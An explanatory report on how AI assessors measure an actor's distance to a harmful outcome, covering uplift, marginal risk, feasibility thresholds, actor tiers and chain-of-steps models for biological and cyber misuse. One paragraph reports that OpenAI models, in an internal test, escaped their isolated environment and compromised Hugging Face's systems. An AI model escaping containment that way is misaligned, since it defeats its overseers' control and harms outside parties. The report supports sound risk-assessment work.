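# How AI changes an actor's distance to a harmful outcome: uplift and feasibility thresholds in risk assessment

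## What distance to a harmful outcome means

In AI risk assessment, the distance to a harmful outcome is the gap between what someone already has and what they would need to cause a particular harm. An AI system can narrow that gap by supplying information, plans or code, or by doing a large amount of work. It mostly cannot supply materials, buildings or permission to enter them. Developers, governments and outside researchers try to estimate how much a given system narrows the gap, and for whom, to help decide whether to release it and with which safeguards. Most of the evidence concerns biology and cyberattacks.

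Suppose an AI system gives expert-level written advice on laboratory biology, and the harm in question is an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Four users have access to the system: a novice, a trained expert, an organisation and a state. The novice has no laboratory, materials or bench experience, so the advice helps them plan the work much more than it helps them carry it out. The expert already knows most of what the system can offer and mainly saves time, with some help on work outside their specialism. The organisation has money, premises and several committed members, but perhaps nobody who can do the science. Its prospects may change the most, because the system supplies the advice it lacks. The state has its own scientists and facilities and could probably manage without the system, though the system might speed up the work.

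The system is the same in all four cases, but it adds the most risk where it removes the obstacle that was stopping the user. The added risk therefore does not rise or fall steadily with the user's skill. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise notes that some actors seeking chemical or biological weapons already have a high chance of success by other routes, so access to a model matters less for them.

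### The basic terms

The *actor* is the person, group, organisation or state whose ability to cause a harmful outcome is being assessed. The *harmful outcome* is a specific event. "Bioterrorism" is too broad, because it covers everything from a contaminated salad bar to a pandemic, and these need very different resources. *Starting resources* are what the actor has without the AI system: expertise, money, materials, facilities, access, people and time. Expertise includes *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that comes from practice and that written instructions do not fully convey.

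The *feasibility threshold* is the level of resources and skill an actor needs to achieve a harmful outcome. *Distance* is the resources and skill the actor still lacks to reach that threshold. The *bottleneck* is the step at which most attempts fail.

An assessor needs a *baseline* to judge what AI contributes. The baseline is what the same actor could do without the AI system, usually with internet search and ordinary software. *Uplift* is the improvement in the actor's success, speed, reach or reliability from adding AI to the tools already available. *Marginal risk* is the risk of real-world harm that the system adds beyond the baseline. Even if AI helps many more people finish a task, or finish it sooner, marginal risk can stay almost unchanged if something else still stops them from causing harm or if hardly anyone wants to try.

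### Ladders and gates

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's August 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, illustrates these ideas with a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point beyond which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The ladder is the set of resources and expertise the actor uses to try to reach it. Most actors start with some rungs in place. A laboratory or a criminal organisation, for example, may already have staff, money, tools or a distribution network. AI adds more rungs by writing code, drafting plans, translating or troubleshooting failures, but others stay missing. A model may explain uranium enrichment, for instance, but the user still has no centrifuges or fissile material.

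The difficulty of causing an outcome doesn't indicate how bad it would be. Breaking into a well-defended computer that holds nothing of value is hard and nearly harmless, while some crude acts of violence are easy and kill many people. An assessor who infers severity from difficulty will therefore spend effort on the wrong scenarios.

CSIS defines the feasibility threshold relative to the actor, which makes sense when actors need different things to cause the same outcome. For example, a small group has to hide its work from the police of the country it lives in, while a state working on its own territory does not. When two actors need exactly the same things and one has more of them, the difference belongs in the measure of their capabilities. Adjusting the threshold as well would count the same advantage twice.

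The ladder is an aid to thought, and CSIS attaches no measurements to its rungs. It also wrongly suggests that resources are interchangeable, when more good advice, for example, does not make up for a missing laboratory. NIST allows for this when it notes that the potential impact may be limited if technical barriers are overcome but operational ones (equipment, facilities, money, staff) are not.

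From the picture CSIS derives six things that an evaluation of a dangerous capability should establish. Put as questions, they are:

1. What is the harmful outcome, and where does its threshold lie?
2. Who is the actor, and what does that actor already have?
3. Which bottleneck does the model remove or weaken?
4. How much does this change speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required?
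5. Which human interventions and physical constraints remain?
6. Could the same capability also strengthen the defence?

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, measure whether a model can do a task, which doesn't answer any of these questions. The second question is enough to rule out a single danger score for a model, because it can only be answered for a particular actor. The sixth question is the easiest to forget. According to CSIS, after an AI-driven intrusion in July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face reported using AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

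### When an impressive capability is dangerous

In the CSIS account, a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. It becomes significantly dangerous when that change lets more people cause the harm, or substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment with which they can do so.

A capability can fail this test in two ways. The actor may already be able to get the same thing elsewhere, so there was no constraint to remove. For example, a model that provides accurate facts about a pathogen adds little if an encyclopedia contains them. Or the capability may remove a real constraint while another remains. AI can write propaganda in any quantity, but political influence also requires an audience that trusts the source, which the model does not provide.

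Recent work on genome design shows that how much closer AI brings someone to a harmful outcome can depend on who is using it. CSIS describes a study in which researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 that worked. The work needed expert researchers, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A novice with the same models would have had a list of sequences but no way to make or test them. For a well-equipped laboratory, or a skilled insider in one, the same capability adds to existing resources.

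A capability still matters when some other constraint keeps the actor from reaching the threshold. It shortens the remaining distance, which leaves less for a new supplier or a recruit with the right training to make up. Assessors are also unsure where most thresholds lie, so an actor who seems to be two steps away may be only one step away.

### Wider access and new harms

AI can raise risk by letting more actors cause a harm that some could already cause, or by letting the most capable actors cause a harm that nobody could cause before. NIST mentions both, noting that models can increase the number of actors able to take part in malicious activity and can provide new methods of causing harm. It adds an intermediate case, in which actors get better at causing harms they could already cause.

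These changes call for different evidence. A trial with novices can detect wider access, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a model helps a leading laboratory do something unprecedented. That requires a test with top experts, which in turn provides almost no evidence about wider access. The actors who gain access may also be governments rather than amateurs. CSIS cites a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI may lower the knowledge barriers to nuclear weapons, an eighty-year-old technology, for states that already have scientific staff, industry or a civilian nuclear programme.

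In cyber security, attention has gone mostly to wider access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reviewed its members' *capability thresholds*, the levels of AI capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. It found that the thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although those groups may be able to do the greatest harm. One argument for this focus is that skilled groups may get less immediate value from the tools and may pay more attention to international norms. But the Forum leaves open how to weigh many slightly improved novices, who together might overwhelm defenders, against one actor newly able to mount a very large attack. This uncertainty seems reasonable, since the answer depends on how much damage each could do as well as on how many people gained a skill.

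### Where the idea of marginal risk comes from

The term became common in the debate over open models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, records that an earlier policy brief urged people to judge open models relative to closed models or existing technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this advice into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst specifies the threat and the actors, describes the risk and defences that exist without open models, presents evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They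 stressed that those six did not show an increase in risk on their own, but were not necessarily wrong.

The procedure can lead to very different conclusions about different uses of AI. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models could depict specific individuals, took little skill to use once someone had adapted them, and ran on a phone or laptop. They judged it low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders had better access to the latest ones.

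That second verdict rested on the stated assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face casts doubt on that assumption. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as reported by CSIS, OpenAI's own models exploited a previously unknown flaw during an internal test, escaped their isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. These were not open models, so the incident does not measure the risk that Kapoor and colleagues assessed, but it does show how quickly an estimate of marginal risk can go out of date.

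The idea reached US government guidance in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, recommended a marginal-risk framework in a report on open weights. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, cited that recommendation in its comments on the first draft of NIST's misuse-risk guidelines, and the AI Alliance urged NIST to adopt the same standard. Both groups had an interest in the standard, since subtracting existing risk makes a release easier to defend. NIST moved toward their position in its second draft, which covers the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". NIST's January 2025 announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists the clarified emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes.

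This second draft appears to be the current version. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and as of December 2025 the timeline from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, showed no later step. The guidelines are voluntary.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, keep the idea that a model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They also point out that small increases across successive releases can add up, which may be the most serious problem with this idea. If a developer approves any model that raises an actor's chance of success by no more than two percentage points over existing tools, five approved releases can raise it by ten points, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next.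 Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. A second comparison, against a baseline fixed at some past date, would show the total increase directly.

### From distance to harm

Distance describes one actor's prospects. To estimate expected harm, an assessor also needs to know how many actors could attempt the harm, their *willingness* (the probability that an actor who could attempt it does), and the damage a success would cause. In the simplest form, expected harm is the product of these three quantities and the probability that an attempt succeeds. Marginal risk is expected harm with the AI system minus expected harm without it.

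Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, builds a six-parameter version for attacks by individuals or very small groups. He starts by asking how much more likely an epidemic is if a study finds that AI enables 10% more science graduates to synthesise a virus. A capability test can't answer this alone. It helps estimate the success term and, through it, how many people could make an attempt, but it doesn't measure willingness or damage.

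AI can change several of these terms at once. Wider access raises the number of capable actors, while a new kind of harm mainly affects the damage. Willingness may also rise because, as NIST observes, assistance can make a complex process look manageable to someone who would otherwise have given up. Righetti accounts for this by doubling the yearly share of capable science and technology graduates who would attempt an attack, from roughly 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Even at the higher rate, a million capable graduates would produce about one attempt every 17 years. That rate could still be a serious concern, because in his scenario a single successful attack could kill millions of people.

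## What an actor already has

Assessors usually sort actors into tiers by their starting resources. In a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti uses five tiers for the misuse of biology and describes each by its people, premises and money.

| Tier | People | Premises | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | One to five, none with more than an undergraduate degree | A basic set-up at home | $10,000 to $1 million |
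| Highly skilled individuals | One to five, with doctorates in a relevant field | Possibly a university facility | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of people with relevant doctorates | A moderately sophisticated facility | $1 million to $100 million |
| Moderately capable group | More than tens of people with relevant doctorates, plausibly with ties to a state | Purpose-built facilities | $10 million to $1 billion |
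| Highly capable group | A world-class team from industry and academia, probably with ties to a state | State-of-the-art facilities | Over $100 million, up to $10 billion |

An actor's budget alone doesn't determine its tier, because the tiers' budgets overlap and the two tiers of individuals have the same budget. Righetti cites estimates of about $30 million for South Africa's former biological weapons programme and $80 million for Iraq's. Either sum would fit both middle tiers, so only a programme's staff and facilities could show which tier it belonged to. The Soviet programme cost an estimated $35 billion, more than three times the highest budget in the table.

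### Degrees and skill

A doctorate is the main difference between the first tier and the second. Assessors rely on degrees because American surveys count how many people earn each kind every year, while no survey measures people's ability to work with viruses. Righetti acknowledges that an assessor could instead sort people by wealth or by how readily they act on their plans.

Even counting the people with relevant skills takes judgement. Righetti estimates that about 3,000 new US doctorates a year, or 30% of all biology doctorates, probably taught relevant laboratory skills. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, using data consistent with Righetti's, counted a little over 500. Righetti's figure is higher because he included people who could learn the necessary skills with practice, whereas Esvelt counted only those who already had them all. Righetti allows for this by assuming a lower success rate.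 He also discounts older doctorates by between 0.5% and 5% a year, because skills fade and techniques change. With this discount, and because fewer people earned such doctorates in the past, the 45 yearly cohorts now of working age are equivalent to about 16.

People with the same degree also differ widely in ability. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a laboratory biologist with a doctorate would struggle to recreate a pathogen outside their specialism. Others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. The categories also become less distinct over time, and Righetti stops his analysis at two years because a science graduate who practises for longer could get the doctorate instead. Degrees are therefore a reasonable way to estimate how many capable people a country has, but a poor way to judge whether a particular person is capable.

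### Organisations that have money and still fail

The 2018 framework from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, assesses what a harm demands of an actor by the expertise and resources required and the organisational footprint, meaning how large an organisation the work needs. It does not use the actor's degrees as a measure. The National Academies rated these requirements a medium concern for recreating a known pathogenic virus. They judged that one person with fairly common laboratory skills and basic equipment could do it, so the organisational footprint would be small.

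A larger group has more labor and money, but it also has more people whom the police might notice. Righetti cites work by Smith and colleagues (2015) on terrorism in the United States, which found that lone actors went an average of about 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and their arrest, compared with about 370 days for groups. Part of that gap may exist because lone actors did very little during those years.

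Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the standard example of a rich organisation that failed to make biological weapons. Righetti cites estimates that the cult was worth between $500 million and $2 billion and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, an amount between what South Africa and Iraq spent. Its weapons team included members with scientific training. After several failed attempts to produce biological agents, the cult turned to sarin.

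Danzig and colleagues (2012), who studied the cult for the Center for a New American Security, suggest why. Contaminated equipment plausibly spoiled one project. In another, the cult may have lacked the tacit knowledge for a procedure that took a skilled researcher six months of practice in a leading laboratory. Both explanations are reconstructions made long after the event. An AI model that could spot a mistake from a description might have helped with the contamination, but it would have helped less with a skill that takes months of practice.

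Expert opinion also suggests that a group's size does not make up for a lack of skill. Rose and colleagues (2024), in a report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, drew on 12 experts to assess how likely different actors were to succeed with a pandemic pathogen. The estimates were 0 to 5% for novices, 40 to 50% for somewhat capable groups, and 55 to 75% for highly skilled individuals. The groups had lower odds than the highly skilled individuals despite having far more money. These figures are rough because they are the standard ranges that British intelligence analysts attach to words such as "remote" and "likely".

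### Persistence

Aum eventually gave up on biology, and most people who try something this hard probably give up much sooner. Persistence is a resource, like money, because someone who will work for a year can fail, learn from it and try again. Righetti estimates that, of the people who spend at least one month trying to build a biological weapon, 32% are still trying after three months, 16% after six, 8% after twelve and 4% after twenty-four. The share still trying is roughly one divided by the number of months. These estimates are very uncertain, and his 90% range for the share who reach a year is 2% to 30%.

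No dataset records this directly, so he combined several kinds of evidence:

- **Past plots.** Rose Hadshar, a researcher, judged from public accounts how long attackers had spent on their plans. Of 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least 38% lasted six months and 23% a year. Of 14 plots by lone attackers, mostly with explosives, at least 33% lasted six months and 7% a year. These are minimums, because many of the plots ended in an arrest.
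- **Preparations.** In a dataset of lone attackers, about half had done something as demanding as firearms training and about a quarter something as demanding as raising money. Righetti converted these activities into months of effort by his own judgement.
- **A survey.** Biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records gave their own estimates. The main text of his report puts their medians at about 35% for three months and 5% for twelve, while an appendix has 50% and 8%.
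- **Everyday persistence.** As a rough check, he looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses.

Terrorism databases probably make attackers look more persistent than they are, because someone who loses interest after a few weeks rarely ends up in one. But people drawn to biological weapons may be more determined than the average attacker, which would bias the evidence the other way. Righetti also assumes that persistence doesn't depend on education, though he accepts that a trained biologist who expects to succeed might keep going for longer.

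These drop-out rates matter for AI because novices need time to succeed. In the survey, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of synthesising a virus was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Combining these figures with the drop-out rates, Righetti finds that people who would put in at least six months account for 85% of the expected successes, although they are only about a sixth of those who put in the first month. An AI system that is useful only after a year of work would therefore reach very few people. To raise the overall success rate by much, it would have to help novices who would otherwise quit after three to six months succeed before then. Righetti considers this a comparatively high bar.

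He illustrates the point with ten imaginary people, eight of whom will work for one month and two for three. One month allows one attempt, with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow three attempts, with a 50% chance of success overall. The expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8. If AI lets everyone fit three attempts into the first month, all ten have a 50% chance and the expected number rises to 5. Making the two persistent people certain to succeed, without helping the other eight, would raise it only to 2.8. The example assumes that people learn as they go, since three independent attempts at 10% each would give only a 27% chance of at least one success.

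AI might also encourage people to persist for longer. Righetti notes that an assessor could include this effect, though his own estimate leaves it out. AI matters less for the most determined people, because someone prepared to work for fifteen years, as the American bomber Ted Kaczynski did, has time to become an expert without it.

### Tiers of cyber attack

The best-known scale of attackers' capacity in cyber security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. It describes who might try to steal an AI developer's models, using five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5.

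| Level | Kind of operation | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
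| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's levels describe operations, whereas Righetti's tiers describe actors. The same intelligence agency might run an OC4 operation against a routine target and an OC5 operation against one it badly wants. Describing operations avoids the easy mistake of assuming that actors will spend everything they have. Al-Qaeda, for example, had an estimated income of $30 million a year but spent about $900,000 on the attacks of 11 September 2001.

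Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine attack scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Some pair one of these levels with a type of attack, such as an OC3 group using ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until they pay. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The estimates came partly from cyber security experts and partly from language models playing experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their result is still a reason not to assume that beginners always gain the most.

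One explanation is that AI helps different attackers in different ways. Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024), a one-page chart from an AI security company, lists what extra expertise might let each of them do. A non-technical person could cause harm once they have access to a system, and a technical non-expert could run an attack from start to finish. A criminal organisation could attack better-defended targets, and a security expert could run a long, stealthy campaign of the kind associated with states. A state might get entirely new methods. Each actor except the state would gain abilities close to those a stronger actor already has. These are hypotheses, and Irregular offers no measurements with them.

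In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that every type of cyber attacker, skilled and unskilled, was already using AI to some degree, with uneven effects. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected that until 2027 only highly capable states would have the money, training data and expertise to make full use of AI in advanced operations. It expected most other groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

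The latest assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looks ahead to 2028. The agency published it with its annual review on 3 November 2026, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK. In the review, the NCSC expects states such as Russia and China to use AI routinely in their cyber operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. The NCSC also considers it highly likely that financially motivated criminals will use AI-powered malware against power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028.

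States also differ in what they already have. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian attackers have been retraining open-source models instead of building their own. Using an open-source model spares them much of the investment that the 2025 assessment treated as a barrier, and other groups can download these models too.

AI may also make it harder to tell which tier an attacker belongs to. Analysts have traditionally judged attackers by the number and sophistication of their techniques. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, warns that these signs no longer reliably show how dangerous an attacker is, because AI lets people with little skill work at a much higher technical level. It bases this warning on a year of threat reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. If the warning is right, defenders who see a sophisticated attack can't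 conclude that a well-resourced group is behind it, and risk assessors can't reliably estimate the number of skilled groups from past attacks.

### Nuclear latency and breakout time

Governments were assessing how close states were to having nuclear weapons long before AI risk became a concern. *Nuclear latency* is the capacity of a state without nuclear weapons to build one. It includes scientists, industry, and plants that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Japan is the usual example because it has a stock of separated plutonium and advanced industry but no weapons programme.

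*Breakout time*, a narrower measure, is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb once it decided to go ahead. For uranium, it depends on how many centrifuges the state has, how efficient they are, and how far it has already enriched its stock. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran capped the centrifuges and the stock to lengthen the breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran went on to enrich more uranium to higher levels, and by 2024 American officials were describing a breakout time of one or two weeks. These figures exclude the time it takes to turn the material into a working weapon.

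Breakout time can be this specific because it measures a physical bottleneck. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but they can't measure a novice's laboratory skill that way, so Righetti had to work from past plots and surveys. Because the bottleneck is physical, advice from an AI system would do little to shorten a breakout time.

### Ability and willingness

A state with a short breakout time may not intend to build a bomb, and assessors need to separate capability from intent for individuals and groups too. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, for example, steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, such as chemical agents, probably in part because an epidemic would also kill people on their own side. Someone acting alone may have fewer people they want to protect, so this restraint could be weaker among the individuals in Righetti's first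 two tiers.

AI may affect ability more than willingness. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review, concludes that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and at greater scale. However, ability can also affect willingness. Righetti assumes that about 0.3 per million laboratory biologists with doctorates would attempt an epidemic attack in a given year, ten times the rate for science graduates. The biologists are more aware that the option exists, and people are more likely to try something they expect to work. The same reasoning supports the higher rate he assumes for science graduates when AI helps them.

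Persistence depends partly on ability and partly on motivation. A person who stops after two months may have found the work too hard or may never have wanted the result very much, and an assessor can't tell which from the length of the plot.

Willingness is also the harder of the two to measure, because plots that fail early often leave no public trace. Public records show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year set out to use it, at least thirty times the recorded rate. Security agencies may be able to narrow that range using unpublished cases, but the AI developers who have to decide whether to release a model usually can't.

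## How a feasibility threshold is modelled

To estimate how likely an actor is to succeed, assessors need a model that turns the actor's starting resources into a probability. The simplest model is a single curve. More detailed models split the path to harm into steps and count how many actors of each kind might attempt it.

### Success as a curve

The crudest picture of a feasibility threshold is a cliff, where every actor below it fails and every actor above it succeeds. Luck and ordinary mistakes make real projects less predictable, so modellers often use an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve instead. The chance of success stays close to zero for actors with very few resources, climbs steeply around the threshold and levels off near 100%. The logistic curve is a common choice:

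P = 1 / (1 + e^(m − x))

P is the chance of success, x is the actor's resources, m is the level of resources that gives a 50% chance, and e is a constant of about 2.718. If an assessor treats m as the feasibility threshold, the actor's distance to it is m − x.

Suppose an AI system gives every user uplift worth one unit of resources.

| Actor's position | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
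|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight units below the midpoint | 0.03% | 0.09% | 2.7 | 0.06 |
| Three units below | 4.7% | 11.9% | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| At the midpoint | 50% | 73.1% | 1.5 | 23.1 |
| Three units above | 95.3% | 98.2% | 1.03 | 2.9 |

The chances of success for the two actors below the midpoint rise by similar ratios, but the actor nearer to it gains more than a hundred times as many percentage points. Expected harm depends on the percentage points, so a finding that AI nearly triples someone's chance of success means little unless the assessor knows the original chance.

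Actors near the threshold, such as an organisation that has money and premises but lacks a scientist, gain the most. Distant actors can still matter if there are enough of them. About 125 actors eight units below the midpoint together gain as much as one actor three units below it.

### A chain of steps

Like the CSIS ladder, a single curve treats an actor's resources as interchangeable. Assessors can avoid this by dividing the path to harm into steps and estimating the chance of success at each. If an actor has to complete every step, assessors multiply these chances to get the overall chance of success.

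If an actor must complete four steps with chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.02, the chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0072, or 0.72%. An AI system that made the first three steps certain would raise this to 2%, the most that help with those steps alone could achieve. A system that only raised the chance of completing the last step from 0.02 to 0.2 would bring the total to 7.2%.

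The last step is the bottleneck, and it matters most because it has the most room for improvement. Doubling the chance of success at any step doubles the overall chance, so raising the last step from 0.02 to 0.04 has the same effect as raising the third from 0.5 to 1. A test could easily miss the first gain, which is only two percentage points, but the second would be obvious. Even a perfect AI system could improve the step at 0.9 by only about 11%.

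Help with the easier steps can also become valuable later. If a new tool or recruit raised the last step's probability of success to 0.6, the chance of completing the chain would be 21.6% without AI and 60% with AI that made the first three steps certain. AI would multiply the chance by the same factor as before, but the gain would be 38.4 percentage points instead of 1.3. The third step, at 0.5, would become the new bottleneck for anyone without the AI system.

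*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to biological misuse, which it divides into six stages. It finds that AI has improved most at the stages that depend on information. These improvements may do little to raise the overall chance of success while the stages that need materials or hands-on skill remain very difficult. The paper calls this reassurance "time-limited" because biological design tools and laboratory automation may weaken those barriers too. Assessors therefore need to keep re-estimating how difficult the hardest stages are, even when all the visible progress is in other stages.

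AI can also help a little with every step. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) illustrates this with scores from an OpenAI experiment. In the experiment, 100 people wrote answers to five tasks that roughly matched the steps in Walsh's chain. Half had a chatbot and the internet, and half had only the internet. Experts scored the answers for accuracy. Walsh treated the scores as chances of success, ran 10,000 simulations and assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll was 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

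These figures correspond to overall chances of 0.5% and 1.7%. Raising the chance of success at each of five steps from about 35% to 44% would produce that difference. The calculation shows how modest gains compound, but it isn't a good estimate of real risk. Someone who writes an accurate answer may still be unable to carry out the step, as Walsh acknowledges. He also reports that OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, so the simulated threefold increase may reflect only noise.

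Errors compound in the same way. For one type of cyberattack by mid-tier attackers, Anterola and colleagues calculate an 8.4% chance of completing the whole chain, using values borrowed from a model of ransomware. But when other researchers tested AI models on a simulated corporate network, the bottlenecks were spreading through the network and getting data out, so Anterola and colleagues varied the success probabilities for those two steps, the first from 0.50 to 0.80 and the second from 0.70 to 0.95. Neither range looks very wide by itself, but together they moved the total from about 5% to about 12%.

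### Many weak actors and a few strong ones

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) combined the curve and the chain to ask who poses the greater biological risk: the many actors with few resources or the few with many. In their model, an actor has to pass a number of independent steps, and the chance of passing each one rises with the actor's power along a sigmoid curve. Power follows a power law, so the number of actors falls by a constant factor each time power doubles, and weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

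In one model, if an attack or other biological event occurred, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest step is the main limit on what actors can do.

A simplified version with two kinds of actor shows how the crossover happens. Suppose there are 10 strong actors, each with a 90% chance of success at each step, and 100,000 weak actors, each with a 20% chance. The table gives the expected number of successes if every actor tries once.

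| Number of steps | Successes by strong actors | Successes by weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 32 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 160 |

Removing a step multiplies the weak actors' successes by five but the strong actors' by only 1.1, because the strong actors would probably have passed that step anyway. In general, weak actors produce more successes when they outnumber strong actors by more than (p_s / p_w)^N to 1, where p_s and p_w are the strong and weak actors' chances of passing each step and N is the number of steps. Here weak actors outnumber strong actors 10,000 to 1 and p_s / p_w is 4.5, so weak actors produce more successes when there are six steps or fewer, and strong actors produce more when there are seven or more.

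The crossover also depends on how willing actors are to make an attempt. If weak actors were a hundred times less likely than strong ones to try, their effective advantage in numbers would shrink to 100 to 1, and they would lead only if the chain had three steps or fewer.

AI can raise the weak actors' expected successes above the strong actors' without removing any steps. In the eight-step case, raising the weak actors' chance of success at every step from 20% to 30% would increase their expected successes from 0.3 to 6.6, compared with 4.3 for the strong actors. If the AI system helped with only six of the eight steps, the weak actors' expected successes would reach only 2.9.

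The result depends heavily on the bottom end of the curve, which nobody has measured. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so if a million people eight units below the midpoint all try, it predicts about 335 successes, even if none of them has a laboratory and all of them would actually fail. Before concluding that weak actors dominate, an assessor should check whether the conclusion comes from evidence about those actors or just from the shape of the curve.

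Sandberg and Nelson's finding is also about who would be responsible if an event occurred, not how likely an event is. Weak actors could remain the less likely perpetrators even if AI made them considerably more dangerous.

People who work on biological risk still disagree about where to focus. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of the risk comes from the many people and groups who would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology became widely available. In the model's terms, the post predicts that the steps will become fewer or easier. Nelson has since argued, with Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that the field concentrates too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states and terrorist groups. Mauroni quotes the passage in *The Continued Overreaction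 to AI and Biotech*.

### One very hard step

Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, objects that weak actors have no realistic chance because of one step, establishing how a newly designed biological agent would spread outside the laboratory. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the ones before it. He argues that spread depends mostly on the environment, so nobody can work it out from the agent's design.

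Montague doesn't expect AI to change this, because he thinks the limit is missing data rather than a lack of intelligence. He compares the problem to solving Y = X + 7 for Y when X is unknown. Developers would also have to repeat the work after every design change. Each round would depend on the results of the last, so a hundred small groups completing one round each would not get as far as one group completing a hundred rounds.

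He concludes that only a well-resourced actor who set out to cause harm could develop such an agent. States have the resources, but most have easier ways to make war. That leaves ideological organisations large enough to pay for the work and small enough to escape notice, and he gives Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The cult's failures with biological agents suggest that such a group can fail even at the earlier steps.

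Suppose the four-step case in the table had a fifth, very hard step that strong actors have a 10% chance of passing and weak actors have a one-in-a-million chance of passing. The strong actors' expected successes would fall from 6.6 to about 0.7, and the weak actors' from 160 to 0.00016. Even if AI then made the other four steps certain for all 100,000 weak actors, their expected successes would be only 0.1.

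Montague disagrees with Sandberg and Nelson less than he suggests. He describes them as finding that weak actors, taken together, account for most of the danger. In their abstract, however, they name powerful actors as the expected perpetrators and say that weak actors overtake them only as the number of steps falls. They also say there that the hardest step is the main limit. Montague's argument is therefore best understood as a claim about how hard one step is, which their model can accommodate.

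Montague has no measurements to support that claim, and his range spans a factor of a thousand. The claim also applies only to new agents. He accepts that an actor could avoid the step by using a known agent, but argues that this would be less dangerous because defenders would already understand it. A known agent could still be dangerous enough to matter. The lower biological thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI, which Anterola and colleagues compare, concern known threats, so Montague's very hard step is little reassurance about them.

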